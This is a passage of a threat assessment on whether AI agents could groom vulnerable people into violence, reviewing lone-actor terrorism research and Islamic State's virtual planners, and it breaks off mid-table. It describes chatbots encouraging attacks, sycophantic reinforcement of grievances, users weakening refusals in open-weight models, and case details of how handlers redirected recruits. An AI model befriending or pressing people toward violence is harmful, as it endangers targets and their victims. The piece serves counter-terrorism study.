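# Could AI agents be used to groom vulnerable people into violence? A threat assessment

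## What exactly is the threat?

Remote grooming toward violence means building a relationship with someone at a distance to get them to commit violence. Human recruiters already do it. In 2015 and 2016 Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who had joined Islamic State in Syria, cultivated followers at home through Facebook and Telegram. His influence reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in the June 2016 attack on the Movida bar in Selangor. (To radicalise someone is to lead them to support or use violence for a cause.) In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) uses Wanndy's story to argue that this kind of recruitment depends on personal attention, and that a recruiter has only so much of it to give. The worry is that an AI system could supply the attention instead.

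Such a scheme has three parties. The operator, who may be one person or a group, directs the grooming and wants the violence. An AI agent finds, messages and befriends the target on the operator's behalf. The target may not know that no human wrote the messages. The victim, whom the target goes on to attack, has no part in this relationship. If the scheme works, the result looks like the work of a lone attacker, meaning someone who carries out an attack alone, whether or not others encouraged or instructed them. This definition of the threat covers any motive. An operator may want to advance a cause, take revenge or serve a foreign state, and a target may act from conviction, for money or out of fear.

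### Agents, models and safeguards

Chatbots and AI agents both run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from masses of text and write by predicting one word after another. A chatbot uses such a model to reply when a user types a message. An AI agent uses the same sort of model to pursue a goal by drawing up a plan, using tools such as messaging accounts, and continuing for many steps without a human prompting each one. Agents can also split a job into parts and pass them to sub-agents, as Yeo notes. This difference matters for grooming because an agent with an account can write to a stranger first, while a chatbot only replies to someone who has opened it.

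Developers use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop a model from helping with harm. Monitoring works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so nobody monitors the conversations and a determined user can weaken the model's refusals. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, thought that worries about secrecy might keep terrorists off online models until offline ones became readily available. That deterrent was already weakening when, five months later, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) listed open-source models and the falling difficulty of customising them among the conditions that favour the threat.

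Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user and confirm the user's beliefs, could both help and hinder an operator. Steady agreement may win the target's trust and harden a grievance the target already holds. But a model that follows the user's lead will not reliably move the target toward the operator's goal. A chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks. Hall observes that even one modelled on Osama bin Laden will supply a recipe for lemon sponge on request. Grooming would need a system that keeps to the operator's goal through weeks of conversation, even when the target changes the subject.

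### The chain from stranger to attacker

The threat requires six things to happen, each with its own ways of failing.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | The agent identifies someone who might be open to the approach | It picks people with no inclination to violence |
| Making contact | The target answers a stranger | The target ignores or reports the message, or the platform closes the account |
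| Gaining trust | The target comes to value the relationship | The target loses interest, or suspects a fraud or a machine |
| Changing beliefs or creating pressure | The target comes to think violence right, or feels unable to refuse | The target enjoys the company and rejects the message |
| Obtaining agreement | The target commits to a particular act | The talk stays general |
| The act | The target carries it out | The target loses nerve, lacks the means or comes to the notice of the police |

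Since failure at any stage ends the attempt, the chances multiply. If an agent finds *N* targets, the number of attacks to expect is

*N* × P(reply) × P(trust | reply) × P(belief or pressure | trust) × P(agreement | belief or pressure) × P(act | agreement),

where the upright bar means "given that the previous stage succeeded". Suppose, for the arithmetic alone, that one target in ten gets through each of the five steps after finding. One attack would then take 100,000 targets. An agent that doubled the share of strangers who reply would double the expected number of attacks, but if almost nobody who agrees goes on to act, twice a tiny number is still tiny. Evidence about the early stages therefore says little about the whole until someone has evidence about the late ones.

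Real people will not pass through the stages at an even pace. Someone who already endorses violence needs no change of belief, so finding such people is valuable to an operator, possibly more valuable than skill at persuasion. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, media researchers and computer scientists, allows for the same unevenness in radicalisation generally, where a person may jump ahead, drop out, or stall indefinitely while consuming extremist material as a kind of entertainment. Readiness for violence does not automatically lead to violence, and the review suggests that it may take a trigger, such as a personal crisis or a direct instruction.

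### Three things that grooming is not

*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says research on AI and terrorism has mostly focused on how violent groups misuse AI, how that misuse may develop and how AI can help counter-terrorism. Much of what counts as misuse does not involve grooming.

AI-made propaganda is the most familiar case. Kunst and colleagues give the example of Islamic State's News Harvest, which has broadcast daily bulletins with AI-generated news anchors. A groomer might well send a target one of these bulletins, but broadcasting them is not grooming, because everyone gets the same bulletin and nobody builds a relationship with the viewer.

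An attacker may also use a chatbot as a planning aid. Allen lists the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs among several attacks and plots in which extremists consulted generative AI beforehand. In this use, the attacker already intends violence and turns to the software for information. Adler (2026) reports in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, spoke in October 2026 of terrorists seeking AI's help with reconnaissance and attack methods.

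A chatbot that reinforces violent ideas with no operator behind it is the hardest case to distinguish from grooming. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had received encouragement from a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner. This could feel much like grooming to the user, but no one had set up the chatbot to produce an assassin. An analysis published by GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, attributes such reinforcement to ordinary design properties, with neither user nor developer steering toward violence. An analysis from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, rates this accidental route a likelier threat than AI propaganda. Kunst and colleagues similarly distinguish "external grooming" by recruiters who use AI from "internal self-radicalization" with a personalised companion.

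This distinction affects what the evidence can show. A case like Chail's may help explain the middle of the chain, where trust in a machine can affect a person who is already unwell or angry. It cannot show that an operator could find such a person, start the conversation and direct it.

### How the idea took shape

Hall's warning grew out of an experiment on Character.ai, an app on which users create and chat with AI personas. Allen recounts that Hall tried a persona its creator had described as a senior Islamic State commander, and its messages glorified the group and tried to recruit him. Hall then built a temporary bin Laden chatbot, with similar results. He wrote about this in the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024 and returned to the subject in his July 2025 annual report.

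That report sorts the terrorist harms of generative AI into seven kinds: more efficient propaganda production, new forms of propaganda, chatbot radicalisation, help with attacks, new methods of attack, evasion of content moderation, and the slow erosion of social trust. Hall judged chatbot radicalisation the most difficult, largely because criminal law requires a responsible human and there may be none behind a chatbot's words. Hall feared a closed loop between a lonely, unhappy person and a chatbot that is patient, friendly and always available. The report also passes on a theory that chatbots could screen people and refer suitable ones to human recruiters, which is the closest it comes to describing a human operator who works through an AI.

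Hall's claim was more limited than the phrase "terrorist chatbots" suggests. He expressly excluded AI agents, citing Janjeva, Gausen and colleagues, who in July 2024 had found no evidence of terrorist groups using generative AI to complete tasks autonomously. The supposed Islamic State commander was probably meant as satire. Chail's case was the only one Hall knew of anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, though Allen's list for 2025 soon made that statement out of date.

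Allen examined the warning in December 2025 and pointed out that, until someone could produce such personas in large numbers and have them seek out users, a recruit would have to find the chatbot, open it and keep coming back. He thought terrorist chatbots were technically feasible but saw little evidence that any existed. To support the claim that they were feasible, he cited an ordinary criminal case in which a man in Plymouth, Massachusetts, used a victim's personal data to make three chatbots that impersonated her and disclosed her identity and whereabouts to strangers. One person with a grudge had therefore already used chatbots to draw strangers into harming someone, without needing to gain their trust or change their minds.

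In his next report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), Hall promised a final report on the digital side of terrorism. The former judge Rupert Jones succeeded him in November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

In March 2026 Kunst and colleagues put chatbots into a larger account of how people come to violence online. It has four stages:

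- In *exposure*, the ranking systems of social media bring a user into contact with extreme or polarising content, often without any search for it.
- In *reinforcement*, repetition and like-minded groups turn curiosity into endorsement.
- In *group integration*, the person's identity merges with a movement, whose apparent members may include bots and AI companions.
- *Violent extremist action* follows in rare cases.

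These stages describe what happens to the person and only partly overlap with the six-stage chain above, which describes what an operator has to accomplish. Most of the process that Kunst and colleagues describe needs no operator. For example, a ranking system can promote enraging videos because its owner wants people to keep watching, without any ideological aim. Recruiters' use of AI to groom people comes in mainly at the third stage, where it is one of two routes.

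The framework adds an argument about rarity to the case for worry. Violent extremists are a very small part of the population, and finding them one by one used to take more effort than it was worth. If AI makes the search easy, an operator doesn't need to persuade ordinary people and can look for the few who are nearly persuaded. Obaidi concedes in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) that AI does not create radicalisation out of nothing and mostly strengthens its hold on people already at risk.

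Kunst and colleagues call the framework a hypothetical guide. They know of no direct study of extremists using language models to automate the slow, friendly phase of recruitment, as criminals do in romance scams. They also say nobody yet understands what psychological leap a person would have to make to follow a chatbot's violent suggestion. The evidence they draw on is fairly good for the chain up to trust and thin from there on.

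Kenneth Yeo, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, covers the part that Hall set aside. His article, from May 2026 or later, describes "agentic proselytisers", AI systems that could identify people vulnerable to radicalisation, approach them through invented personas and keep up a personal exchange with each. Yeo thinks agents could increase the scale of radicalisation, since recruiters could leave the routine work to software and concentrate on strategy. He does not expect agents to change how radicalisation works.

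To be feasible, such a system must be able to persuade people, which Yeo thinks existing models can do, and to make a credible first contact, which requires accounts on the platforms people use. Yeo wavers on whether agents can do the second yet. His introduction calls the use of such agents by lone actors "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", but his conclusion discusses what would follow *if* agents became able to create and run false accounts by themselves. He says more plainly that, when he wrote, there was no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. This deserves some weight because it did not help his argument for urgent preventive rules. However, it does not cover individuals working alone, and an early attempt might well go unnoticed.

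### What a threat model has to establish

A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could come about. For remote grooming, it has to establish who would do it, with what ability, against whom, with what result, and with how much uplift. Uplift is what AI adds to what the operator could have done without it. Showing that an AI system can be charming or persuasive answers only part of the question about ability and none of the other questions.

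The motive to use AI agents for grooming may vary between groups. Hall points out that some organisations, including al-Qaeda, highly value authentic messages from senior leaders and may not want to leave doctrine to a machine. He expected more enthusiasm on extreme right-wing forums. An operator with no doctrine to protect would lack this reason for restraint. The operator would also need a model that complies with instructions, accounts that stay open, and an agent that stays consistent with each target for as long as the relationship lasts.

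The question about targets is how many people could be moved to violence and whether anyone could identify them from their online activity. The results could be a shift on an attitude questionnaire, a declaration of support, a promise to act or an attack. These are very different outcomes, and it is easy to treat evidence of one as evidence of another. Hall gives a reason for caution, noting that people produce a great deal of harmful material online but little terrorism results from it.

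Measuring the uplift AI gives to grooming requires comparing how an operator does with AI to how the same operator would do with only a phone and a few fake profiles. Hall cites a similar comparison by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, who examined plans for biological attacks made with and without the help of language models. In 2023 they found no statistically significant difference in how feasible the plans were. That result applies only to the models of that year, but the same method can be used to study grooming.

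AI could add to the threat by raising the share of targets who go on to act, or by raising the number of targets while that share stays the same. Yeo's argument rests on the second. Kunst and colleagues make a case for the first as well, because a human accomplice may at some point voice doubt, fear or moral hesitation, and an AI companion tuned to affirm its user would not. Experiments on persuasion and trust can test the first, at least in its early stages. Assessing the second requires evidence about cost, the platforms' defences and how many people are susceptible.

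Hall also states the skeptical view that terrorists will exploit generative AI as they exploit any technology, such as vans, and that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might mean the issue is overblown. He weighs this against the history of the internet, which changed terrorism years before the law caught up. Neither consideration measures uplift. If operators used software to groom the same targets they would otherwise have groomed themselves, and the same number of attacks followed, AI would be involved in every case but the uplift in violence would be zero.

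## How does someone become a lone attacker, and who is vulnerable?

Remote grooming can only work on people who could be brought to attack someone, and the best studied of them are those who have already done so. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists, meaning lone attackers with an ideological cause, and concentrated on what they did before their attacks. It found no uniform profile. Many were socially isolated, but not all. They rarely acted on impulse, and they regularly took part in the activities of a wider movement or organisation. In most cases, other people had known about the grievance, the beliefs or the intention to use violence.

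### Why no profile fits

The FBI found no common profile either. Its behavioural analysts reviewed 52 lone-offender attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the Department of Justice. All the attackers were men, but UPI (2019) reported that the analysts found no other characteristic common to them all. John Wyman, who headed the centre that did the research, said "there's no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat.

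*Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025) put the idea to a harder test with a larger American dataset. It recorded 217 variables, many of them about childhood, trauma and mental health, for 319 people who carried out domestic extremist attacks between 2001 and 2020. The team, from the research organisation CNA, then used a clustering algorithm to group these people by overall similarity. None of the ten resulting clusters amounted to a distinctive life history. The clusters did not match ideologies either, except for environmental or animal-rights extremism and conspiracy theories.

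Lone terrorists are not clearly separate from mass murderers. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) compared the two groups in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* and found that they overlapped and that no profile fitted only one group.

One explanation is that many different routes lead to the same act, which psychologists call equifinality. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, a case study of the gunman in a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark, found several grievances, a deprived background, repeated rejection, a grandiose personality, violent fantasies and signs of depression in the months before the attack. The study could not determine how much any of these had contributed. Another attacker might share only two of these factors, and a great many people who have most of them never hurt anyone.

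### Mental illness and isolation

Mental illness is the trait people most often suspect in lone attackers. Corner and Gill (2015), in *A False Dichotomy?*, found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher among lone-actor terrorists than among terrorists who acted in groups. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so this does not mean illness was 13 times as common. If a hypothetical 3% of group members were ill, their odds would be 3 to 97, and odds 13.49 times higher would mean that about 29% of lone actors were ill and about 71% were not.

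*Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma and colleagues, 2022) pooled the available studies and found significantly higher rates of mental disorder among lone actors than among other terrorists, but rates broadly in line with those of the general population. It estimated that 17.4% of terrorists of all kinds had a diagnosed disorder at some point in life, against 29% of the general population, according to McBride and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference between lone actors and other terrorists is that groups turn away recruits they consider unreliable.

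The averages may still hide higher rates of particular disorders. *Radicalisation in adolescents*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which 8% of lone-actor terrorists had schizophrenia, a higher rate than in the general population. The field is unsettled, however, and the review found that reported rates of mental health problems ranged from zero to 57% across samples of radicalised adults. UPI reported that 13 of the 52 attackers in the FBI's sample had a psychiatric diagnosis. Mental illness may matter a great deal in one person's case, as it seems to have in Chail's, without being necessary for an attack. It is not sufficient, since almost nobody with a mental illness ever attacks anyone.

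Lone attackers are often not isolated from other extremists. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) studied 55 lone attackers and would-be attackers from Europe and North America, most of them drawn from the 119 in *Bombing Alone*. Of these 55, 62% had contacts with clearly radical, extremist or terrorist individuals, and 31% had at some point been recognised members of or participants in such groups, though often on the fringes. McBride and colleagues scored each of their offenders on 20 variables that suggested ties to other extremists. Most scored in the middle of the range, which suggests that attackers don't divide neatly into loners and group members. Offenders with low scores were not necessarily socially isolated. The man who shot at Republican politicians at a baseball practice in 2017 scored four, on a scale where the highest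 score was 25, but he was married and had for a time run a successful business.

The threat from online grooming depends partly on whether online ties can replace ties in person. *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study of lone actors by two of the same researchers. It found that those who talked with like-minded people online were more likely to do so face to face as well, and less likely to carry out a violent attack successfully. This counts somewhat against the idea that online company alone usually produces attackers. But the data ended in 2011, before companion chatbots, and the finding is a correlation. People who talked online may have been easier for the police to catch. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, which drew on specialist risk assessments, found that the internet played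 an important part in the radicalisation of people who attacked alone or in pairs, and a lesser part for those who attacked in groups.

### Risk factors and ordinary people

Without a profile, researchers look for risk factors, which make an outcome more likely, and protective factors, which make it less likely. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, combined 127 studies containing 206 samples from 20 countries. They expressed each factor's strength as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation a factor accounts for.

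Most of the relationships were small or very small. Age, income, education and similar background factors tended to have the weakest links with radicalisation, although researchers study them most. Psychological factors and those known from ordinary crime, such as low self-control or a criminal history, tended to have the strongest. The "moderate" correlations began at *r* = 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation, and the largest was 0.63, which accounts for about 40%. Most of the studies took measurements at only one point in time, so they cannot establish whether the factor or the radicalisation came first. There is also less evidence on outcomes closer to violence, with 101 factors tested against radical attitudes but only 33 against radical behaviour.

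To know whether a factor distinguishes attackers, we also need its base rate, which is how common it is in the whole population. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 paid survey volunteers in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or a recent crisis. The volunteers more often had children or had been to university, and 89% said their families disapproved of violence.

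Several supposed warning signs were fairly common among people who had attacked nobody. About 20% of the volunteers questioned directly had looked at an extremist group's propaganda, 11% had interacted with extremists online and 13% had expressed a desire to hurt others. The volunteers had suffered some kinds of misfortune more often than the terrorists, including money troubles, disrespect and a death in the family. This difference may be an artefact of how the data were collected. The volunteers reported their own troubles, while the information on the terrorists came from court papers, news reports and other public sources, which may leave out things like a broken promise or an unpaid bill.

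The comparison with the volunteers also has weaknesses. Because people may hide embarrassing facts, the researchers also tried an indirect method. One group of volunteers counted how many of five harmless statements applied to them, and another did the same with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages should equal the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. For online contact with extremists, the averages were 1.15 without the sensitive statement and 0.75 with it, which implies an impossible prevalence of minus 40%. The researchers went back to the direct answers, which may understate the true rates. The groups also differed by sex, since 98% of the terrorists were men but only 45% of the volunteers were, and simple comparisons of percentages do not separate the effects of sex from those of other factors.

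### Radical opinion and radical action

Many people have some contact with extremist ideas but few attack, so the ideas cannot be the whole explanation. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko account for this with a two-pyramid model, which Wolfowicz and colleagues adopt. One pyramid sorts people by opinion. At its base are those who do not sympathise with violence for a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who justify the violence, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to act. The other pyramid sorts people by what they do, from the majority who do nothing for the cause, through legal activists and people who break the law for it, to terrorists.

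Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and the model includes no set path from one to the other. A person can be at the top of the opinion pyramid and the bottom of the action pyramid. According to Wolfowicz and colleagues, this is true of most people with radical opinions, and fewer than 1% of them ever commit radical violence. Radical attitudes and behaviour are still strongly correlated, which is possible because nearly everyone who attacks for a cause may believe in it, even though very few believers ever attack.

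The 1% figure depends on who counts as radical. Surveys will find far more people who sympathize with a violent cause than who feel a duty to kill for it, and a smaller proportion of the sympathizers will act. Newer figures suggest that even a desire for violence is an uncertain guide to who will act. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism and Histories of Violence Perpetration* (2026) reports that about 7% of the general population express a desire to engage in violence, as do 28.6% of non-violent radicals and 68.4% of violent extremists. The desire is more common among those who act, but many non-violent radicals also express it, and almost a third of violent extremists do not.

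Changing someone's mind is therefore only part of producing an attack, and possibly the easier part. If the 1% figure applies, an AI agent that persuaded a thousand people that political violence is justified might add fewer than ten attackers. The number could be higher, because the figure mostly describes people whom nobody was pushing to act, and a groomer who kept pressing a target might raise it. It could also be lower, because people may hold opinions they reached themselves more firmly than ones a stranger talked them into. Since the opinion and action pyramids are separate, a groomer might also lead someone to violence with little or no conversion, as some human recruiters have done.

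### How an attack comes together

Belief has to combine with other things before it leads to an attack. Schuurman and colleagues treat the motive to attack as a product of a person's situation, so it can also fade. To keep going, a would-be attacker has to think the attack is possible. This takes some practical ability and the capacity to overcome the ordinary moral resistance to hurting people, which earlier research suggests is harder alone than in a group. Motive and ability reinforce each other. Someone who feels able to act may become more determined, while someone who cannot see how to do it may give up.

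The 55 cases fit this account reasonably well. At least 71% of the attackers made some kind of plan, and only 11% decided on the spot. The researchers could identify a trigger in 44% of cases, such as a personal setback or seeing someone else use violence successfully. They take this as a sign that believing in violence is seldom enough to make someone start planning. Nearly half of the attackers had been violent before.

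Crises also precede lone attacks that have no political cause. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* cites one of the earliest comparisons of lone-actor terrorists with people who killed in schools or workplaces, which described most of the differences as superficial and found precipitating crises common in every group. British researchers with access to unpublished data reported in *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* that the vast majority of lone-actor terrorists in the UK showed elements of all four of these before their attack or arrest: a grievance, a growing intention to act, increasing capability and attack planning.

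In the cases that Schuurman and colleagues could date, the process of becoming an attacker took months and sometimes years. Involvement with radical circles tended to come first, then talk about violence, and most practical preparation began only after that. Most of the attackers also had to take account of constraints such as how well protected a target was.

A conversation with a person or a machine can influence someone's grievance and confidence. It has much less effect on whether that person loses a job or has a weapon within reach, or whether a relative notices something. An operator would need the grievance, crisis, ability and opportunity to be present at the same time in a person who was still talking to the agent.

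In the same research, 78% of the 55 people studied had external sources of encouragement or justification, mostly ideological material and admired attackers. But someone else pressed or guided the person to carry out the attack in only two cases. Grooming may rarely work, or few people may have tried it. The low number could also reflect how the sample was chosen, because researchers were looking for lone actors and may have classed anyone directed by a group as something else.

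### How often did others know?

Leakage is when a would-be attacker reveals the intention to others before the attack, deliberately or carelessly. Definitions vary, and some include the disclosure of extreme views. The table draws on the 55 cases of Schuurman and colleagues, a 2016 study of lone-actor terrorists by the British security think tank RUSI, and two FBI studies. The figure for the 52 American attacks comes from Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*, and the figure for active shooters comes from ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter*.

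| Sample | What others learned beforehand | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 55 lone attackers and would-be attackers, Europe and North America | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
| The same 55 | Suspicious and potentially violent activity | 58% |
| The same 55 | A wish to commit some unspecified attack | 33% |
| The same 55 | Specific intentions, such as whom the person meant to kill | 26% |
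| Lone-actor terrorists in the RUSI study | Extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
| 52 lone-offender terrorist attacks, United States | Research, planning or preparation | 25% |
| 63 active shooters, United States | Violent intentions | 56% |

So people around the attackers usually knew what they believed, but in about three cases out of four they did not know the plan. RUSI's 46% also covers extreme views, so it looks low beside the 86%. Part of the gap may be because Schuurman and colleagues picked the cases with the fullest record of planning and preparation, where somebody was more likely to have heard something.

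Attackers also differed in whom they told. In the RUSI study, religiously inspired attackers directed 45% of their leakage to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. Among the 55, specific threats were made more often in person than online. McBride and colleagues found that offenders with stronger ties to other extremists were more likely to leak, though those ties explained only about 3% of the variation. Offenders with no clear ideology leaked less.

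Leakage would be a problem for an operator, who cannot control what a target tells a brother or a colleague. A patient listener online might reduce leakage, if the target confides in the agent instead of in people who might object, or increase it, if rehearsing the idea makes the target more talkative. The studies of leakage cannot settle this, because few of the attackers in them had such a listener.

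### Younger suspects

Most of these findings come from adults. The 125 terrorists in *The Base Rate Study* had an average age of about 34, and the median age in the CNA database was 30. The terrorism suspects European police now arrest are often much younger. Police in 21 EU countries arrested 486 in 2025, and around a third were under 18, mostly boys. These figures come from Europol, the EU's police agency, as reported by the Associated Press in Fortune's *A third of EU terror suspects arrested last year were under 18* (2026).

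Not everyone arrested is an attacker. EU countries reported 45 attacks that year, about half of which failed or were foiled, and six people died. Arrests also depend on what the police look for. But Bartjan Wegter, the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, described a real change, saying that violence organised in online networks "by young people, for young people" had been increasing for two or three years. Europol keeps no statistics on this kind of violence, partly because definitions differ.

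Ideology may matter less to some of these young people. In Finland in 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three female students. He had allegedly shared a manifesto that said he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting" but gave no political motive. Wegter described a fascination with violence and a wish for status in online communities. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* describes a similar mixture among young adults, with recent attackers combining political symbols with personal humiliation and admiration for earlier killers. In such cases there may be little or no political belief for a groomer to instil, and the opinion pyramid is less useful for explaining the violence.

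Research on this group is still limited. The CNA team left out nine attackers because they were under 18, and *The Base Rate Study* surveyed only people aged 18 to 50. According to Wegter, these young people usually have no criminal record, which is one of the more useful warning signs in adults.

### Can this research predict who could be groomed?

Much research on terrorism starts from people who became terrorists and asks what they had in common, without looking at people who had the same traits but did not become terrorists. Gill and colleagues call this sampling on the dependent variable. They avoided one version of the problem by including 227 people convicted of terrorism in the UK or killed while committing it, whether or not they had used the internet, but everyone in the sample was still a terrorist. A review cited in *The Base Rate Study* found 50 empirical articles on the factors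 linked to violent extremism, and only six of the studies had a control group.

Hindsight can also make warning signs look more predictive than they are. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied a standard list of 18 warning indicators to the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 72% of them present. That may help threat assessors recognise a dangerous combination in someone they already know about, but it doesn't show how many angry, isolated men would score as high and never attack. Similarly, Good Morning America reported that bystanders had been worried at some point in all 52 of the FBI's cases, but in *The Base Rate Study* 23% of ordinary people knew of someone with an extremist ideology and 8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence.

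McBride and colleagues' data also have gaps. They could not identify anyone responsible for 237 of the 599 attacks in the period they studied, and they found more information about notorious attackers than about obscure ones. They state that their data cannot be used for predictive modelling.

Predicting who could be groomed is even harder, because almost nobody in these samples was groomed. A person who would never have looked for a violent cause might respond to a persistent friend, and someone with every recorded risk factor might ignore a stranger's message. The research supports only general claims about groups of people. Violence is more likely among those with a history of crime or violence, low self-control, a grievance and a recent crisis, and less likely among those restrained by other people and commitments.

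Weak prediction is a greater obstacle for the police than for an operator using an AI agent. A false alarm can lead the police to waste an investigation and invade an innocent person's privacy, while an operator who picks the wrong person wastes a few messages. How much this helps the operator depends on how many people they must approach to find one of the few who are susceptible, and on how many of those people would report it.

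## Did Islamic State's online coaching of attackers work?

Islamic State has already tried much of this using people rather than AI. From about 2014, some of its members used social media and encrypted messaging apps to guide sympathisers in other countries toward attacks. Researchers call these members virtual planners, and their record is the closest available evidence on whether remote grooming toward violence works. They were involved in a large share of the group's plots in the West. Most of those plots failed, and there is little evidence that their help made attacks more likely to succeed.

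### What virtual planners did

In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit counts a plot as virtually planned only if Islamic State operatives guided the attackers through sustained online contact and the attackers had no physical connection to the group, such as having trained or fought with it.

The planners worked within a hierarchy. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) report in *ISIL's Virtual Planners* that Islamic State assigned each planner a region that matched their nationality and languages. The best-known English-speaking team had only about a dozen members, mostly Westerners, and worked from Raqqa in Syria. The FBI nicknamed it the Legion, according to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*.

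The planners mostly chose among people who had already declared their sympathy for Islamic State, and some of those people contacted the planners first. Munir Abdulkader, an Ohio man who later pleaded guilty to plotting to attack government officers, had voiced support for Islamic State on Twitter before he contacted Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker and the Legion's most prominent member. A 17-year-old in Melbourne also looked for Islamic State members online before contacting Hussain in April 2015, according to AVERT Network's *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State*. Planners who made the first approach could be refused. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man who had been debating with Islamic State members on social media, refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack. The planners therefore skipped much of the six-stage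 chain, and their record provides little evidence about whether a stranger can convert someone who has no sympathy for the cause.

Keeping a recruit committed took more of a planner's attention. Planners offered praise, religious approval and a sense of taking part in something important. Elton Simpson, who with an accomplice attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, in May 2015, had asked a contact in Somalia to help interpret his dreams. The answers seemed to point him toward violence. But Simpson didn't need converting, since he had tried to join a Somali jihadist group as early as 2009.

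Planners also had to deal with recruits' second thoughts. In France in 2016, Rachid Kassim persuaded a young woman, Sarah Hervouët, to prepare for an attack in which she expected the police to kill her. When she lost the will to do it, Kassim put her in touch with other women who were planning a different attack, which failed.

Advice on the attack itself covered the target, the method and how the group could claim credit, usually through a recorded pledge of allegiance. Some planners also persuaded people who wanted to travel to Islamic State territory to carry out attacks at home instead. The help was often limited. An FBI official, Michael Steinbach, described planners who motivated a person, offered a choice of targets and left the rest to the recruit.

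### The Anzac Day plot and the Lutchman case

In 2015 Sevdet Besim, from Melbourne, planned to kill police officers on Anzac Day, when Australia and New Zealand remember their war dead. Zammit's case study, *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (2017), traces the online instructions he received on choosing whom to attack, making preparations, staying committed and getting publicity. One of the people urging Besim on was a schoolboy in Blackburn, in the north of England, who later pleaded guilty to inciting terrorism. International Business Times reported that an exchange between them about wildlife included the idea of sending a kangaroo packed with explosives at police officers.

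Police arrested the boy at 14 for threatening to behead his teachers, according to the Reelz television documentary *Terrorism Close Calls*. Officers then discovered that he had more than 24,000 Twitter followers and a link to the plot in Australia. So an adolescent with no evident expertise could do at least part of a virtual planner's job, and his recklessness helped to expose his role.

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe regular contact between the plotters and Neil Prakash, an Australian who had joined Islamic State. But police linked both Prakash and the plotters to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne, so some of the trust may have come from a local scene that predated the messages.

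Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, found contact details for Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, an Islamic State planner, in one of the group's documents and wrote to him in December 2015. Lutchman wanted to join the group in Libya, but al-Sudani told him he had to prove himself first with an attack in the United States. Al-Sudani suggested New Year's Eve and promised to vouch for him afterwards. By 28 December Lutchman had chosen a restaurant where he meant to take hostages and kill them. All three of his accomplices were working for the FBI, which arrested him two days later, after he recorded his pledge of allegiance.

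Lutchman's case is fairly good evidence that a handler can quickly redirect a willing person. In less than a month, and without meeting him, al-Sudani helped turn Lutchman's wish to travel into a plan to kill. The case is much weaker evidence that Lutchman would have carried out the attack, since his supposed accomplices were never going to let it happen.

### How many plots involved a planner?

The counts depend on what researchers accept as a planner's involvement. The European count is based on *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016), which identified 19 plots with online instruction. Zammit removed three in which returned foreign fighters took part. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens produced the American count, and Zammit the Australian one.

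| Place and period | Plots with a planner | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, January 2014 to October 2016 | At least 16 of 38 (42%) | Online instruction from members of Islamic State's networks, with no returned fighters involved |
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 8 of 38 (21%) | Some form of digital communication with a planner |
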